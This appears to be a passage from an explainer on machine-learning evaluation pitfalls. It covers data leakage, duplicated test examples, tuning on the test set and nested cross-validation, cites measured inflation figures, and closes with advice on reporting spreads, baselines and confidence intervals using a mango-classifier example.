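Vabalas and colleagues showed that faulty validation can also produce misleadingly high accuracy. They generated 50 columns of pure noise, on which no classifier can beat 50%, and used all the data to select the columns that looked most useful before cross-validating. The reported accuracy was well above 50% in small samples and still too high with 1,000 examples. When they selected columns separately within each training set, accuracy returned to 50%. On data with a real but modest signal, correct validation levelled off at about 77% accuracy, while the faulty version often gave 100% with fewer than 60 examples.

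*Leakage* is an error that lets information about the test set into training. Roth and Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured its effect by running a faulty and a correct procedure on the same splits. The table gives the average rise in AUC in hundredths, so +4.0 means, for example, a rise from 0.90 to 0.94.

| Mistake | Roth, up to 2,047 data sets | Sharma, 8 data sets |
|---|---|---|
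| Scaling columns using all the data | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | – | −0.1 |
| Selecting columns using all the labels | +1.8 (tables with many columns per row) | +1.9 (with noise columns added) |
| Replacing categories with their average label, test labels included | +2.1 | +2.4 |
| Copying 20% of the test examples into training | – | +1.5 |
| Using the test set to decide when to stop training | +0.8 | – |
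| Choosing the best of ten configurations on the test set | +4.0 | – |

Including the test rows when scaling does little harm because they hardly change a column's mean and spread, and neither statistic uses the labels. Including them when selecting columns by their labels can do much more harm. Sharma added 150 noise columns to the four real ones in the Iris flower data, and selecting 25 columns using all the labels raised the AUC by 0.049.

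Part of the gain from choosing the best of ten configurations is real, because some were better than others and Roth's correct procedure picked one at random. The false part matters most on small data sets. The total gain was 0.115 with 50 rows and 0.039 with 10,000. For neural networks, the choice might be between widths, learning rates or numbers of epochs. If ten settings all have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors, the chance that at least one scores 30 out of 30 is 35%. Choosing the split or seed with the highest score has the same effect. Collins and colleagues warn that researchers may be tempted to split the data again until they like the result.

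Duplicates are likely to be especially misleading for networks that interpolate, although neither Roth nor Sharma tested neural networks. Roth found that copied rows inflated the scores of unrestricted decision trees and nearest-neighbour rules most, since these methods memorise individual examples. An interpolating network also gets every copied test example right if the copies have the same label. If a share d of the test set is copies and the network's accuracy on the rest is a, it scores d + (1 − d)a.

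Such copies are common in public data. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) reports that 17 of the 128 data sets in the UCR archive, a standard collection for classifying time series, have test series identical to training series. In one of them, PowerCons, 37% of the test series are copies, so an interpolating network that got 80% of the new series right would score 87%. In another 24 data sets, the split handles recordings from the same source wrongly. For example, the training and test sets may both contain hand movements from the same five people when the task is to recognise movements in new people. The shopper would make this mistake by testing on mangoes from the trees that supplied the training set, if the aim is to judge mangoes from other trees.

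Near-duplicates across the training and test sets can also raise test accuracy. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examined six collections of malicious programs converted to images. Removing near-duplicates across the split lowered accuracy by 5.3 to 10.5 points on the four collections with many near-duplicates, and made no measurable difference on the other two.

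Researchers can also create copies themselves when they balance a data set by adding repeated or synthetic examples of a rare class. If they do this before splitting the data, copies or near-copies of test examples end up in the training set. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) traced inflated scores on a widely used customer data set to synthetic examples added before the split, and found no such inflation when training gave the rare class more weight instead. Roth found that repeating rare examples before the split raised the AUC by 0.25 on tables of 50 rows and by 0.07 on tables of 2,000.

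The remedy is to split the data first and do everything else, including scaling, column selection and balancing, inside the training set. Settings should also be chosen on held-out data that is separate from the test data. Nested cross-validation does this by choosing settings through cross-validation within each training set and using the outer test fold only to score the result. *Benchmarking AutoML for regression tasks on small tabular data in materials design* (Conrad, Mälzer and colleagues, 2022) used this method on twelve data sets, most with fewer than 1,000 rows, because the choice of split could change the results substantially.

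### What a sound report contains

A report on a small data set should cover several splits and several seeds. If every split is crossed with every seed, as in the ten-by-ten grid of Raste and colleagues, readers can see how much each contributes to the variation in results. If computing time allows only 20 training runs, using a new split and a new seed for each run is better, because retraining on one split doesn't show how much the score varies with the choice of test set. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) describes a team that first kept one test set and re-split only the remaining data. The final score depended so strongly on which examples were in that test set that the team switched to re-splitting the whole data set and reporting the spread of scores.

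For classification, Eve and colleagues also recommend stratified splits, which keep the class proportions the same in every part. Stratifying made little difference for the image networks that learned their task, but it halved the single-split variance of one that often failed to learn and gave nearly the same answer for every image. Without stratification, that network's score depended mostly on the mix of classes in the test set.

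It is better to report the whole distribution of scores, because an average or a single split can hide occasional failures. Eve and colleagues compared two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on predicting the star ratings of reviews, using 3,000 labelled reviews for training. XLM-RoBERTa won on most single splits, but it sometimes failed badly, and BERT had the slightly higher mean accuracy. Comparing the models on a single split ranked BERT first in 24% of trials, and comparing their averages over 20 splits did so in 56%.

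The report also needs a confidence interval and the scores of simple baselines on the same splits. It should state what the researchers fixed before they saw any test results, and how they checked for duplicates and examples from the same source.

Instead of claiming 30 out of 30, the shopper might then report results for 20 networks, from five-fold cross-validation repeated four times with a new seed for each network. Suppose their test accuracy averages 96% and ranges from 87% to 100%, with six perfect scores, and the nearest-neighbour rule averages 95% on the same splits. The 20 networks make 600 test predictions, but on only 150 mangoes, so the confidence interval should be based on 150, which gives a range of about 92% to 98%.
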